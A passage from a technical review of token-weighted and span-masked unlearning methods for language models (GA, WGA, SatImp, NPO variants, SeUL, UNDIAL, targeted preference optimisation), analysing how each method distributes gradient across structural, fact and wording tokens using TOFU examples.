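The same small model can simulate the whole running example, starting from invented confidences of 0.995 for the twelve structural tokens, 0.90 for the two fact tokens and 0.60 for "predominantly". Each token's logits move independently of the others, and each share is a fraction of $1-p$ summed over all tokens.

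| Point in training | Structural | Fact | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 9% | 30% | 61% |
| Step 30 | 4% | 28% | 68% |
| Step 80 | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| All tokens near zero | 80% | 13% | 7% |

By step 30, the model's confidence in "predominantly" has dropped to about 0.02, so that token's gradient can barely grow further. Confidence in the two fact tokens is still near 0.79. By step 80 it has fallen to about 0.01, and each fact token contributes as much to the update as "predominantly" does.

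The last row follows from the ceiling on the gradient. Every collapsed token contributes about the same amount, whatever its kind, so each kind's share of the update roughly matches its share of the tokens. Grammar and template tokens therefore dominate, because they make up most of the sentence.

With independent logits, the structural tokens would need about 1,000 steps to fall to a probability of 0.5. In a real model they can fall much sooner, because updates driven by the other tokens can lower their probability too. A structural token that drops from 0.995 to 0.90 contributes 20 times as much to the update as before. If all twelve did so while the other three tokens had probabilities near zero, the structural share would be 29%. This would fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that the loss on template tokens rose relative to the loss on names during unlearning.

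Which tokens dominate the updates over a whole run therefore depends on when the developer stops training. In this example, wording tokens dominate a very short run, and fact tokens dominate a moderately long one. A run that continues into general collapse mostly trains against grammar.

Puning Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, observed three stages in real runs on TOFU. The stages became visible in a variant of GradDiff that updated the model only on a fixed fraction of each answer's tokens, the ones with the highest confidence, which made both the loss and the gradient fluctuate much less. The model first forgot the target data quickly. It then recovered some of the knowledge it was meant to keep but had lost, while the forgetting held. In the last stage the forget loss rose further, but the extra forgetting mainly harmed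 the rest of the model. They recommend stopping in the second stage.

The $1-p$ rule would predict the smoother curves, because keeping only the most confident tokens removes the suppressed ones, which have the largest gradients, from every update.

The retain term in GradDiff can counteract the gradient from a collapsed forget token, but only after the model's predictions on retain text have been damaged somewhat. The retain gradient is also proportional to $1-p$, so it is small while the model still predicts the retain text well. Suppose one collapsed forget token and one retain token have directly opposed gradients. With equal weights, the two terms balance only when the model's confidence in the retain token is also near zero. With the weights that Yüce and colleagues settled on, 0.12 for forgetting and 0.80 for retaining, they balance at a retain confidence of 0.85. That may be one reason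 they ended up with such a small forget weight after tuning.

### The G-effect and the factor 1/p

The G-effect of Wang and colleagues follows this kind of change through training. With $U$ for the objective that the unlearning program minimises and $R$ for the loss on some chosen data, it is

$$G = \nabla_\theta R \cdot \nabla_\theta U.$$

A small step against the gradient of $U$ changes $R$ by about $-\eta G$. A negative $G$ means the step raises the loss on the chosen data. This is the goal on the forget set but harmful on any other data. In the TOFU run, $G$ fell to about $-350{,}000$ on the forget set and fell similarly on data the model should have retained.

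For plain gradient ascent, $U$ is the negative of the loss on the forget text. If $R$ is the loss on the same text, then $G = -\|\nabla_\theta R\|^2$, so the forget-set curve is the negative squared length of the gradient. A value of $-350{,}000$ corresponds to a length of about 590. Because the length is squared, if every token's gradient becomes a hundred times longer, $G$ becomes 10,000 times larger in magnitude and could go from $-35$ to $-350{,}000$. The growth of $1-p$ is therefore enough, in principle, to account for a fall of this size.

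On retain data, $G$ is the product of the forget gradient and the retain gradient. Both can grow in norm, the first as the probabilities of the forget tokens collapse and the second once damage from unlearning has lowered the model's confidence in the retain texts.

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the excess to the inverse confidence, $1/p$, which grows without limit as $p$ falls but cancels out in the gradient with respect to the logits. When confidence falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, $1/p$ rises from 100 to 10,000, while the L1 norm of the logit gradient rises only from 1.98 to 1.9998.

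The timing of the curve is also evidence against a $1/p$ factor that grows without limit. If $1/p$ set the length of the gradient, the most extreme values should have come at the end of the run, when confidences were lowest, but they came between steps 20 and 40. The $1-p$ rule doesn't explain the later return towards zero either, since $1-p$ stays near 1 for a collapsed token. The gradient must have shrunk in the layers below the logits, or the gradients of different tokens must have begun to cancel.

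Wang and colleagues conclude that much of gradient ascent's later updates goes to tokens the model has already stopped producing, and that a weight that shrinks as the model's confidence in a token falls can prevent this. This practical conclusion does not depend on the factor $1/p$.

### Weights that fall, and weights that rise

A weighted forget objective multiplies each token's log-probability by a token weight $w_t$:

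$$\sum_{t} w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

If the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, the token's logit gradient becomes $w_t(e_y - q)$ and its L1 norm becomes $2w_t(1-p)$. The product $w(1-p)$ is therefore the useful quantity for comparing weights, rather than $w$ alone.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues proposed, uses the confidence itself:

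$$w^{\text{WGA}} = p^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls. In this scheme, called saturation weighting, a token loses influence over further updates as the model forgets it. Yang and colleagues derived the same formula differently. They started from the weight $p/(p+\tau)$, with $\tau = 1$, which they took from work on detecting whether a model has seen a text in training, and simplified it to $p^\beta$, which they called SimSat, for simple saturation.

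Their second weight, SimImp, for simple importance, does the reverse:

$$w^{\text{SimImp}} = (1-p)^{\beta}.$$

The next table compares the product $w(1-p)$ for all three methods, with $\beta = 1$ for both weights.

| Confidence $p$ | GA | WGA | SimImp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

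WGA barely changes the gradient of a confident token and removes nearly all of the gradient of a suppressed one. As unlearning lowers a token's probability $p$, the token's influence peaks at $p = \beta/(\beta+1)$, where $\beta$ is WGA's exponent. With $\beta = 1$, the peak is at 0.5, and the influence is equally small at 0.01 and 0.99. SimImp does not shrink the gradient of suppressed tokens, and it strengthens gradient ascent's existing bias toward uncertain tokens. A token at 0.1 gets 81 times the gradient of a token at 0.9, compared with 9 times under plain ascent.

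WGA's weight is largest at $p = 1$, where the gradient is zero. Koh and colleagues summarise WGA as a method that penalises high-confidence tokens, which is true of the weight but not of its product with the gradient. For example, a function word with a confidence of 0.995 has a weight of almost 1 but a product of only 0.005.

### Importance by way of low confidence

The name "importance" comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues hand-labelled the key words in TOFU answers. Four team members reviewed each item and kept a label if at least half of them agreed. The team gave key tokens a fixed weight of 0.7 and all others 0.3. Key tokens were mostly among the lower-probability tokens in their answers, so the team replaced the labels with the formula $(1-p)^\beta$, which needs no annotation.

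Training itself may cause part of that correlation. The ranking covers the whole unlearning run, not just the start, and a method that weights key tokens more than twice as heavily as the others will tend to push them down the ranking. Confidence is also low where the text could easily have been phrased differently. This affects the formula more than the labels, because an annotator can leave "predominantly" unmarked, while SimImp gives it the largest weight in the sentence.

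To get both properties at once, Yang and colleagues multiplied the two weights. Their method, SatImp, uses

$$w^{\text{SatImp}} = p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2},$$

with $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ in their main experiments. The weight is zero at both ends and largest at $p = \beta_1/(\beta_1+\beta_2)$, or 0.83. The gradient itself contains another factor of $1-p$, so it peaks lower, at 0.71.

Koh and colleagues write SatImp as $p^\alpha(1-p^\alpha)$, which differs from the original formula. With $\alpha = 5$, their version peaks at 0.87, but they give the peak as $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, or 0.83, which is the original formula's peak. At a confidence of 0.99, their version gives a weight of 0.047, about five times the original 0.0095, so anyone using it would train harder on near-certain tokens.

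The settings used for SatImp also vary enough to change what it does. Yüce and colleagues tuned it on TOFU and chose $\beta_1 = 1.43$ and $\beta_2 = 0.17$. With a second exponent this small, the importance factor is 0.89 at $p = 0.5$ and still 0.46 at $p = 0.99$, so the weighting is close to WGA's.

These weights change which tokens dominate the very first update. The shares below use the starting confidences of the running example.

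| Weight | Structural | Fact | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GA) | 9% | 30% | 61% |
| WGA, $\beta = 1$ | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| WGA, $\beta = 2$ | 16% | 44% | 39% |
| WGA, $\beta = 7$ | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| SimImp, $\beta = 1$ | under 1% | 11% | 89% |
| SatImp, $\beta_1 = 5$, $\beta_2 = 1$ | 1% | 48% | 51% |

The weight intended to emphasise important words gives nine tenths of the update to a replaceable adverb. The weight intended only as a brake shifts the update from the adverb to the genre. A larger exponent strengthens this shift but also increases the share that goes to structural tokens, which would receive the entire update if the exponent were very large.

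This happens only because the model assigns higher confidence to the fact tokens in the example than to the wording token. If "predominantly" had a confidence of 0.90 and the two genre tokens 0.60, WGA with $\beta = 7$ would give the fact tokens about 17% of the update instead of 58%. A function of $p$ can select tokens in a range of confidences, but whether the fact tokens fall in that range depends on how the model learned the text.

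### One brake for the whole answer

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), an older and widely used method, also amounts to a weight on gradient ascent. Let $P$ be the current model's probability for the whole answer and $P_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that a frozen copy from before unlearning gives it. NPO minimises

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{P}{P_{\text{ref}}}\right),$$

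where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Differentiating with respect to $\log P$ gives the weight

$$w^{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2P^{\beta}}{P^{\beta}+P_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $P$ equals $P_{\text{ref}}$ and the weight is exactly 1, so the first update is the same as under gradient ascent. The weight then falls towards zero as the answer becomes less probable. With the commonly recommended $\beta$ of 0.1, it reaches one half only when the answer has become about 59,000 times less probable, which corresponds to a rise of 11 in the summed loss.

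Since all tokens of an answer share this weight, NPO can only shift influence between answers, not between tokens within an answer. It can also slow the forgetting of a fact because of another word in the sentence. If the model's confidence in "predominantly" fell from 0.60 to one in a million while its confidence in every other token stayed the same, the weight for the whole answer would drop to 0.42, although the genre would be as easy to extract as before.

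SimNPO, a later variant, drops the frozen copy and divides by the number of answer tokens $T$. With its margin parameter set to zero, its weight is

$$w^{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{2P^{\beta/T}}{P^{\beta/T}+1}.$$

Here $P^{1/T}$ is the geometric mean of the token confidences. A single weight still applies to the whole answer, but its usual exponent of around 2.5 makes it reduce the updates more strongly than NPO's weight does. If the confidences of the two fact tokens and the wording token in the example all fell to 0.01, the second factor would drop from 0.94 to 0.18, while NPO's weight would still be 0.42.

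Wang and colleagues also proposed a version for single tokens, TNPO, which compares each token's confidence $p$ with its confidence $p_{\text{ref}}$ in the frozen copy:

$$w^{\text{TNPO}} = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

A token that has kept its original confidence has a weight of 1, whether that confidence is 0.995 or 0.60, whereas WGA gives the token at 0.60 less weight from the start. The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects the weights of single tokens. When a token's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.01, a $\beta$ of 1 lowers its weight to 0.02, but a $\beta$ of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.78.

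Researchers disagree about which tokens NPO favours. According to Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues assumed that it concentrates on key tokens. Yang and colleagues argue that it favours tokens the model has not yet forgotten. They plotted weight against loss during training and found that NPO and SimNPO tended to give large weights to tokens with high likelihoods, so they class both methods as saturation weighting.

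The formula supports Yang and colleagues' account of what the weight responds to. $w^{\text{NPO}}$ depends only on how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value, not on a token's meaning or its position in the sentence. But their plots, too, need care when read token by token. NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, whether it is a full stop or a genre, and whether or not it still needs unlearning, so any correlation between a token's likelihood and its weight comes from comparing different answers.

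TNPO can weight tokens within an answer differently, and it gives more weight to those whose probabilities have fallen least, which are often structural. These tokens still do not necessarily dominate the gradient. With $\beta = 1$, a fact token whose probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.45 has a weight of 0.67 and a product $w(1-p)$ of 0.37, while a structural token that has stayed at 0.995 has a weight of 1 and a product of 0.005.

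### A loss with its own minimum

Yüce and colleagues build the WGA weight into the loss itself. For each token, they minimise the saturated loss

$$\ell(p) = p^{\beta}\log p.$$

Plain gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, which has no lower limit. The saturated loss is zero at $p = 1$ and approaches zero again as $p$ approaches 0, so it must have a minimum in between. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is

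$$\ell'(p) = p^{\beta-1}(1+\beta\log p),$$

which is zero at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, where the loss is $-1/(e\beta)$. Yüce and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ controls the target probability of the forget update, with smaller values suppressing the text more strongly.

Whether training actually moves towards that target depends on a programming detail. If the program differentiates the whole formula, the logit gradient is

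$$p^{\beta}(1+\beta\log p)\,(e_y - q).$$

The term in brackets changes sign at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$. The update lowers the token's probability when $p$ is above this value and raises it when $p$ is below. If the program instead treats $p^\beta$ as a constant, the logit gradient is $p^\beta(e_y - q)$, which never changes sign.

The constant-weight version is also the exact gradient of a simple function:

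$$p^{\beta}\,\nabla\log p = \nabla\!\left(\frac{p^{\beta}}{\beta}\right).$$

When its weights are treated as constants in taking the gradient, WGA minimises $p^\beta/\beta$, which reaches its lower limit at a confidence of zero. With $\beta = 1$, it minimises the sum of the token probabilities. Ascent keeps pushing these probabilities towards zero, but more and more slowly.

The difference is very large for large exponents. Yüce and colleagues selected $\beta = 7$ for their own method on TOFU, which puts the minimum of the saturated loss at a confidence of 0.87. If a program differentiated the whole formula, training would push each token's probability toward 0.87, and greedy decoding always picks a token whose probability is above 0.5. Training would also raise the probability of "predominantly", which starts at 0.60 in the running example, because the loss is lower at 0.87.

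| $\beta$ | Where Yüce and colleagues use it | Minimum of $p^\beta\log p$ | Peak of $p^\beta(1-p)$, constant weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | their method, TOFU | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 2.25 | their method, RWKU | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 2.14 | WGA, TOFU | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | WGA, RWKU | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The third column gives the value at which training would settle if the program differentiated the weight. The last column gives the value at which a token has the most influence if the program treats the weight as a constant, in which case training continues below that value.

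The papers suggest, but do not settle, that the weights are treated as constants when the gradient is computed. Koh and colleagues write the weights of WGA, SimImp, SatImp and TNPO with a stop-gradient copy of the parameters, so the program uses the current probabilities but does not differentiate through them. However, they are describing other people's methods after the fact. Yüce and colleagues say that they hold their learned token scores fixed while updating the model, but these scores are a separate factor from $p^\beta$, and their account of $\beta$ as a target probability is correct only if the gradient passes through $p^\beta$.

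At the minimum of the saturated loss, $p^\beta$ equals $1/e$, or about 0.37, for every $\beta$. But Yang and colleagues' plots show more and more of the WGA weights approaching zero during training, which is what would happen if the weights were treated as constants when computing the gradient.

Yüce and colleagues' results point the same way. Their WGA run on TOFU with the 8-billion-parameter Llama used $\beta = 2.14$, so a fully differentiated loss would be lowest at a confidence of 0.63. If every token had stayed near that level, greedy decoding would still have reproduced the answers in full, but extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.979 to 0.046. This isn't proof, because a large step could carry a token past the minimum, and the gradient pulling it back from 0.05 is only about a seventh as strong as the one pushing it down from 0.90. It would be odd, though, for that to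 happen in almost every answer.

If the weights are constant, the minimum at $e^{-1/\beta}$ affects the loss curve but not where training ends. As confidence falls from 1 to 0, the printed value of $p^\beta\log p$ falls from zero to $-1/(e\beta)$ and then rises back to zero. Past the minimum, a developer who watched only this number would see the forget loss getting worse even though the model was still forgetting.

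The theorem of Yüce and colleagues concerns learning which tokens to forget together with the model's parameters. They state that it requires only a token loss that is bounded below, so it applies to both $p^\beta\log p$ and $p^\beta/\beta$. The plain $\log p$ of gradient ascent does not meet this condition because it has no lower bound.

Their full method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), adds a learned score $g$ between 0 and 1 for how specific a token is to the forget text. The score appears twice, as a multiplier and in the exponent:

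$$g\,p^{\beta g}\log p.$$

Yüce and colleagues say that the score in the exponent makes updates on uncertain tokens smoother and weaker while the scorer is still learning. With constant weights, this is true only at high confidence. Every token starts with a score of one half. At $\beta = 7$ and a confidence of 0.90, raising the score to 1 increases the weight $g\,p^{\beta g}$ from 0.35 to 0.48. Below a confidence of about 0.82, the higher score gives the smaller weight. At 0.50, the weight is 0.044 for a score of one half and 0.008 for a score of 1. ATWU therefore weakens its updates earliest on the tokens scored most firmly as facts, and tokens with a score of one half that have already lost much of their probability still get larger weights than fully scored tokens at the same confidence.

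## Answer-only masks and span masks

A weight that depends only on confidence treats a genre and an adverb the same if the model finds them equally hard to predict. A mask can separate them because the developer chooses before training which tokens get a weight of 1 and which get 0. The most common mask follows the question-answer format of the data, giving answer tokens a weight of 1 and question tokens a weight of 0.

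### How an answer-only mask works

The program joins the question and the answer into one sequence and inserts the chat template, the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. The model predicts the next token at every position in the sequence. The program excludes the question and template tokens from the loss, usually by labeling them −100, which standard loss functions skip. It then sums the loss over the answer tokens and computes the gradient of that sum.

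The mask applies to the token being predicted, not the position it is predicted from. The model predicts the answer's first token at the last position of the prompt, so that position has a loss. Masking one position too many drops the first answer token, which may be the most important one in a short answer such as a bare name.

The question still affects the update, because the answer positions read from it through attention. Take one attention head in the last layer, and let $W_V$ be the matrix that turns each position's vector into the content other positions can read. Its gradient is

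$$\nabla_{W_V} L = \sum_{t} m_t \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, \delta_t\, h_s^\top.$$

Here $m_t$ is the mask on the prediction made at position $t$, $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$, $h_s$ is the vector at position $s$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of that prediction's loss with respect to the head's output. The mask removes terms from the sum over $t$ but not from the sum over $s$, so if the model attends to "Carmen Montenegro" in the question when it predicts her father's profession, the vectors for her name still enter the gradient.

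The update can therefore change how the model processes her name, although no loss is computed on the name in the question. In lower layers, the gradient also flows back through the question positions. Some of this change is necessary, since the goal is to break the link between the name and the profession. But the same update also affects how the model processes "parents" and "professions", which occur in questions about other authors too.

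### What the benchmarks mask

Maini and colleagues apply this mask both when they fine-tune a model on data about the TOFU authors and when they run gradient ascent. The fine-tuning never trained the model to predict the questions, so ascent on them would have little to reverse. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines TOFU and two other benchmarks in one code base that handles both chat-style data and plain text. Koh and colleagues built their experiments on that code, and their forget loss sums over only the answer tokens, with the question as context.

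These definitions leave open whether the answer includes the end-of-text token, which marks the end of the reply. Running the code and comparing the number of unmasked labels with the number of answer tokens shows whether it does. If the token is included, it contributes little to the update at first, because the model is almost certain to predict it after the final full stop. If its probability later collapses, gradient ascent keeps training the model not to stop. Under GradDiff, the retain answers end with the same token, so training on them pushes its probability back up.

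A reply that runs on is weak evidence of this problem, because general collapse produces much the same output. Maini and colleagues show an answer that trails off into "running running running" after two epochs of a method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

Continuous text, such as a news article or a memorised web page, has no answer span, so every token after the first has a loss. In TOFU, the question supplies Carmen Montenegro's name, but in a biography the model would have to predict it, and gradient ascent would lower its probability. To mask such a text, a developer has to find the spans some other way.

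### What remains in the answer

Even with an answer-only mask, most loss terms in a typical TOFU answer come from words that do not state the fact. Koh and colleagues use a question about the professions of Carmen Montenegro's parents as an example. The answer opens with a clause about both parents having respectable professions and continues, "her mother worked as a Waiter/Waitress, while her father was an Optometrist."

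The whole answer has 19 words, counting "Waiter/Waitress" as one, and only two of them name a profession. Four repeat parts of the question (the two words of her name, "parents" and "professions"). The other 13 provide grammatical structure or reflect a choice of phrasing, and the writer could have left out the first clause without losing any of the requested information.

The word "an" is a borderline case between grammar and content. It hints at the father's profession, because it would have to be "a" if he were a teacher. A mask that covers only the two professions leaves this hint in place.

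Narrower masks remove most of these words from the loss, and the size of the update then depends on how many tokens the program divides the loss by. With the invented confidences used earlier for "Love Inspired", a mask that keeps only the two genre tokens reduces the summed $1-p$ from 0.66 to 0.20. If the program still divides by all 15 tokens, the update shrinks to 30% of its original size. If it divides by the two remaining tokens, the update grows to more than twice its original size. Two runs with the same mask and learning rate can therefore differ in how strongly they unlearn, although Adam evens out part of the difference.

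### Low-probability spans

An early span mask was SeUL, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*, tested on the same 200-token web sequences that Jang and colleagues had used. SeUL runs gradient ascent only on spans that it treats as sensitive. Its automatic rule assumes that private details are rare in the training data, so the original model should find them improbable. The rule selects each token whose log-probability is below a threshold, such as the average for the text, fills gaps between selected tokens that are at most two positions apart, and joins neighbouring tokens into spans. (The printed formula for the average gives the sum instead. No token can fall below the sum, so a program that followed the formula would select nothing.)

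The rule typically errs by selecting unusual phrasing. In the "Love Inspired" answer, the average log-probability corresponds to a confidence of about 0.95, so the rule selects the two genre tokens and "predominantly". Dropping the other tokens raises the adverb's share of the first update from 61% to 67%. The rule can also miss a private detail that the model has memorised well enough to predict with near certainty.

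Wang, Zeng and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a few examples and had it mark sensitive spans. ChatGPT then scored each span from 0 to 2 without seeing the rest of the text, and the team discarded spans that scored 0. This check favours strings that look private on their own, such as an email address, over a word like "Optometrist", which is private only in connection with a person.

They compared the methods with two human annotators on 50 texts, and included a tool that marks named entities such as people, places and organisations.

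| Method | Spans per text | Share of the text | Human-marked spans covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.8 | 3.1% | – |
| Named-entity tool | 19.2 | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Low-probability rule | 8.6 | 13.7% | 72.0% |
| ChatGPT with check | 4.5 | 9.5% | 75.1% |

Human annotators marked about 6 tokens in each 200-token text, and the low-probability rule marked about 27, so fewer than a quarter of the rule's tokens could match the human marks. The rule also missed 28% of the human-marked spans, and ChatGPT missed about 25%.

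### Nouns and names

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, chose tokens by part of speech. Their basic method, UNDIAL, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the original model's logit for the actual token at each position and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities, rather than using gradient ascent. The focused variant, FUNDIAL, does this only for nouns or named entities, which it finds with the spaCy parser, so function words have no loss.

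Such a mask matters much more for UNDIAL than for gradient ascent. If $p'$ is the actual token's probability after the subtraction, the L1 norm of the first logit gradient is $2(p-p')$, which is large when the model is confident. At $\gamma = 10$, one of the settings Dong and colleagues tested, a token with a confidence of 0.995 has a target of about 0.009. The table shows both losses on the "Love Inspired" answer, with no mask and the same invented confidences as before.

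| First update | Structural | Fact | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9% | 30% | 61% |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 10$ | 83% | 13% | 4% |

Without a mask, UNDIAL at first mostly unlearns grammar and template text. Dong and colleagues found that FUNDIAL, the masked version, preserved text quality better than UNDIAL at a similar level of forgetting, but gradient ascent may not benefit as much from the same mask.

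Part of speech is also a poor guide to which words answer the question. In the answer about Carmen Montenegro's parents, a noun mask should select her name, "parents", "professions", "mother" and "father" as well as the two professions. An entity mask should select her name but miss both professions, because they are not named entities. Koh and colleagues noticed the same problem in the "Love Inspired" answer, where these masks select "author" and "Aysha Al-Hashim", which only repeat the question. A noun mask can also select only part of a fact, such as "engineer" in "civil engineer", because "civil" is an adjective.

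The rule suits plain passages better because no question supplies the person's name, so the model has to recall it. Dong and colleagues tested the rule on passages, and they acknowledge that nouns and entities may still not match the sensitive information.

### Words that answer the question

In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) divide each forget text into "unwanted words", which carry the target information, and "general words". For TOFU, they asked ChatGPT to pick out the words that directly answer the question, include the author's name only if the question asks for it, and leave out "father" or "mother" when the question is about the parents' jobs. In the answer about Carmen Montenegro's parents, only the two professions should count as unwanted words.

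Three ChatGPT runs on the 1% forget set gave similar labels. For each pair of runs, 87% to 91% of the words marked in either run were marked in both. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, since ChatGPT could make the same mistake every time.

The MUSE benchmark uses news articles and Harry Potter novels as forget texts. Because a book in MUSE was too long for ChatGPT's input, Zhou and colleagues labeled the words with DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks. They hid one word at a time and labeled it general if DistilBERT predicted it exactly, and unwanted otherwise. A synonym counts as a wrong prediction, so wording that could easily have varied gets labeled unwanted. A name that recurs in a passage is likely to be mislabeled as general, because DistilBERT can copy it from another mention. On TOFU's 5% split, ChatGPT's labels gave better results than DistilBERT's.

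Zhou and colleagues also replaced the forget loss. Their logit preference loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i\right)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of unwanted tokens, $z_i$ is the current logit of the $i$-th of them, and $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ is its logit in a frozen copy from before unlearning. Differentiating with respect to $z_i$ gives $\frac{2}{n}(1-\sigma(\beta d))$, where $d$ is the average drop in the logits so far. At the start this is $1/n$ for every unwanted token, whatever the model's confidence in it. A fact that the model predicts with a probability of 0.995 gets the same push as one at 0.60, whereas gradient ascent would almost ignore it. As the logits fall, the push fades for all unwanted tokens together.

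This loss also has no direct gradient on the logits of other words, whereas gradient ascent raises them in proportion to their probabilities. Zhou and colleagues see this omission as a way to avoid distorting the rest of the distribution. But softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a model could reduce the loss by lowering all logits at a position equally, without making the unwanted word any less probable.

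The full method, targeted preference optimisation, adds ordinary training on the general words of the same forget text. If ChatGPT labels "an" as general, this second term trains the model to keep predicting "an" just before "Optometrist".

### Attributes that only the answer states

In *Decouple to Forget*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) target a sensitive attribute only if the answer states it and the question does not. They reason that the user already knows what the question contains, and that the rest must come from the model's memory. Two annotators applied this rule to the 400 question-answer pairs in TOFU's 10% forget set and marked 1,739 spans, more than four per answer. When GPT-4.1-mini repeated the extraction, it reproduced 93.6% of the spans exactly.

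Besides masking, the method trains the model on edited answers. GPT-4o lists the facts in each answer and writes replacements for the sensitive ones, so that "is a civil engineer" becomes "works in a technical field". A preference loss then trains the model to favour the edited answer over the original, with extra weight on the sensitive spans and their replacements.

The rule is easy to apply to one question-answer pair but works less well across all the pairs about a person. One TOFU question asks for the full name of the author born in Taipei on a given date. The rule exempts the date because it appears in the question, although another question could ask for it. In an example about a different person, the question asks what a street address means to her, and the answer reveals that it is her home. The rule should exempt the address too, but Cong and colleagues replace it. The private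 fact is the link between the woman and the address, which a mask can represent only by selecting particular words.

Cong and colleagues also tested wrong span labels. With the correct spans, the forget rate, a score for how well the model suppresses the target facts, was 0.89. Widening every span by five tokens raised it to 0.93 but lowered the relevance of answers to the forget questions from 4.20 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. Moving the spans to harmless text lowered the forget rate to 0.78, and removing the extra span weight lowered it to 0.72. The original model scored 0.02, so most of the measured forgetting evidently did not depend on where the spans were.

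### What a weight of zero protects

The main argument for a hard mask is that structural tokens can come to dominate the update in long runs. In the earlier simulation, they made up 9% of the first gradient-ascent update but 80% once every token had collapsed. If the loss covers only "Love" and "Inspired", those words provide the entire direct update at every step, and the model is never trained directly against shared language.

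A mask can also protect general knowledge inserted into a deletion request. Wang, Zeng and colleagues added the sentence "Trump is the 45th president of the United States" to every forget text. GPT-Neo still completed the sentence correctly after SeUL, but not after unlearning on the full texts. They show only one continuation from each model, so the result is only illustrative.

Zhou and colleagues tested ChatGPT's labels with gradient ascent itself on TOFU's 5% split. The table gives model utility, TOFU's combined score for everything the model should still know. Before unlearning, model utility was 0.76 for Llama 2 7B and 0.63 for Llama 3.2 3B.

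| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GA, whole answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GA, unwanted words only | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| GradDiff, whole answer | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| GradDiff, unwanted words only | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The mask helped the larger model substantially but had almost no effect on the smaller one. TOFU's forget quality was at most 0.01 in all eight runs, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so none produced a model that resembled the retrained one.

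A token with zero weight in the loss can still change in probability, because all tokens share the model's parameters. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the unwanted words, the loss on the general words still rose, so they added ordinary training on those words. The SeUL results suggest the same effect on a larger scale: on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the share of tokens the model guessed correctly fell from 91.1% to 29.4%. The low-probability rule selects roughly 14% of a text, so if the model had lost only the selected tokens, the share would have fallen to about 77%.

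The stopping rule probably contributed to this. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept Jang and colleagues' threshold, which requires the model to predict the whole text no better than a text it has never read. A run that masks most of the text can therefore stop only after the masked words have become less predictable too.

### Missed tokens and exposed labels

Under gradient ascent, wrongly including a full stop that the model predicts with a confidence of 0.995 adds almost nothing to the first update. Wrongly leaving out a fact token removes all direct pressure on it, and the fact may survive unless updates from other tokens suppress it. In a short run, a mask should therefore include doubtful tokens that the model predicts confidently, but leave out low-confidence tokens unless they clearly belong to the fact. In a longer run, the probabilities of the extra tokens can collapse, and including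 them then becomes harmful.

Some answers have no clear span to mark. When a question asks how an author's background influenced her work, the information may be spread over several phrases, and Cong and colleagues treat them all as one target. They also argue that a model can reconstruct a fact from aliases or related details even after training has suppressed the marked words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for hazardous scientific knowledge, which is too diffuse to assign to particular words.

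A narrow mask also leaves the sentence around the fact intact. The model can still begin "her father was an", and gradient ascent does not specify what should follow. The most likely result is a fluent sentence with a different profession, which may be false. Cong and colleagues avoid this by training on a vague but true replacement.

The labels are themselves sensitive, because a file of marked spans lists the details that someone wanted removed and leaves out the surrounding text that made them hard to find. Dong and colleagues object to unlearning methods that train a helper model on the forget text, because anyone who obtained the helper would have the data, and the same objection applies to a label file.

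Making the labels can also expose the data. Zhou and colleagues entered the TOFU answers into ChatGPT's web interface, and the method of Cong and colleagues needs two calls to an outside model for each forget example. This is harmless when the authors are invented, but a company handling a real deletion request would be sending private text to another firm. SeUL's low-probability rule, spaCy and DistilBERT can all run on the company's own machines, as can the automatic token scores that later methods compute from the model itself. However, the first three most often fail to separate the fact from the words around it.

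## Scores for finding the tokens that carry the fact

A developer without labels can compute a score for each token and apply the forget loss mainly to the highest-scoring tokens. Each published score makes a different assumption about fact tokens: that they are hard for the model to predict, that only the forget data makes them predictable, that they depend on the question, or that the model can unlearn them without performing worse on the retain set. Wording tokens often meet these conditions too.

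### Low confidence and entropy

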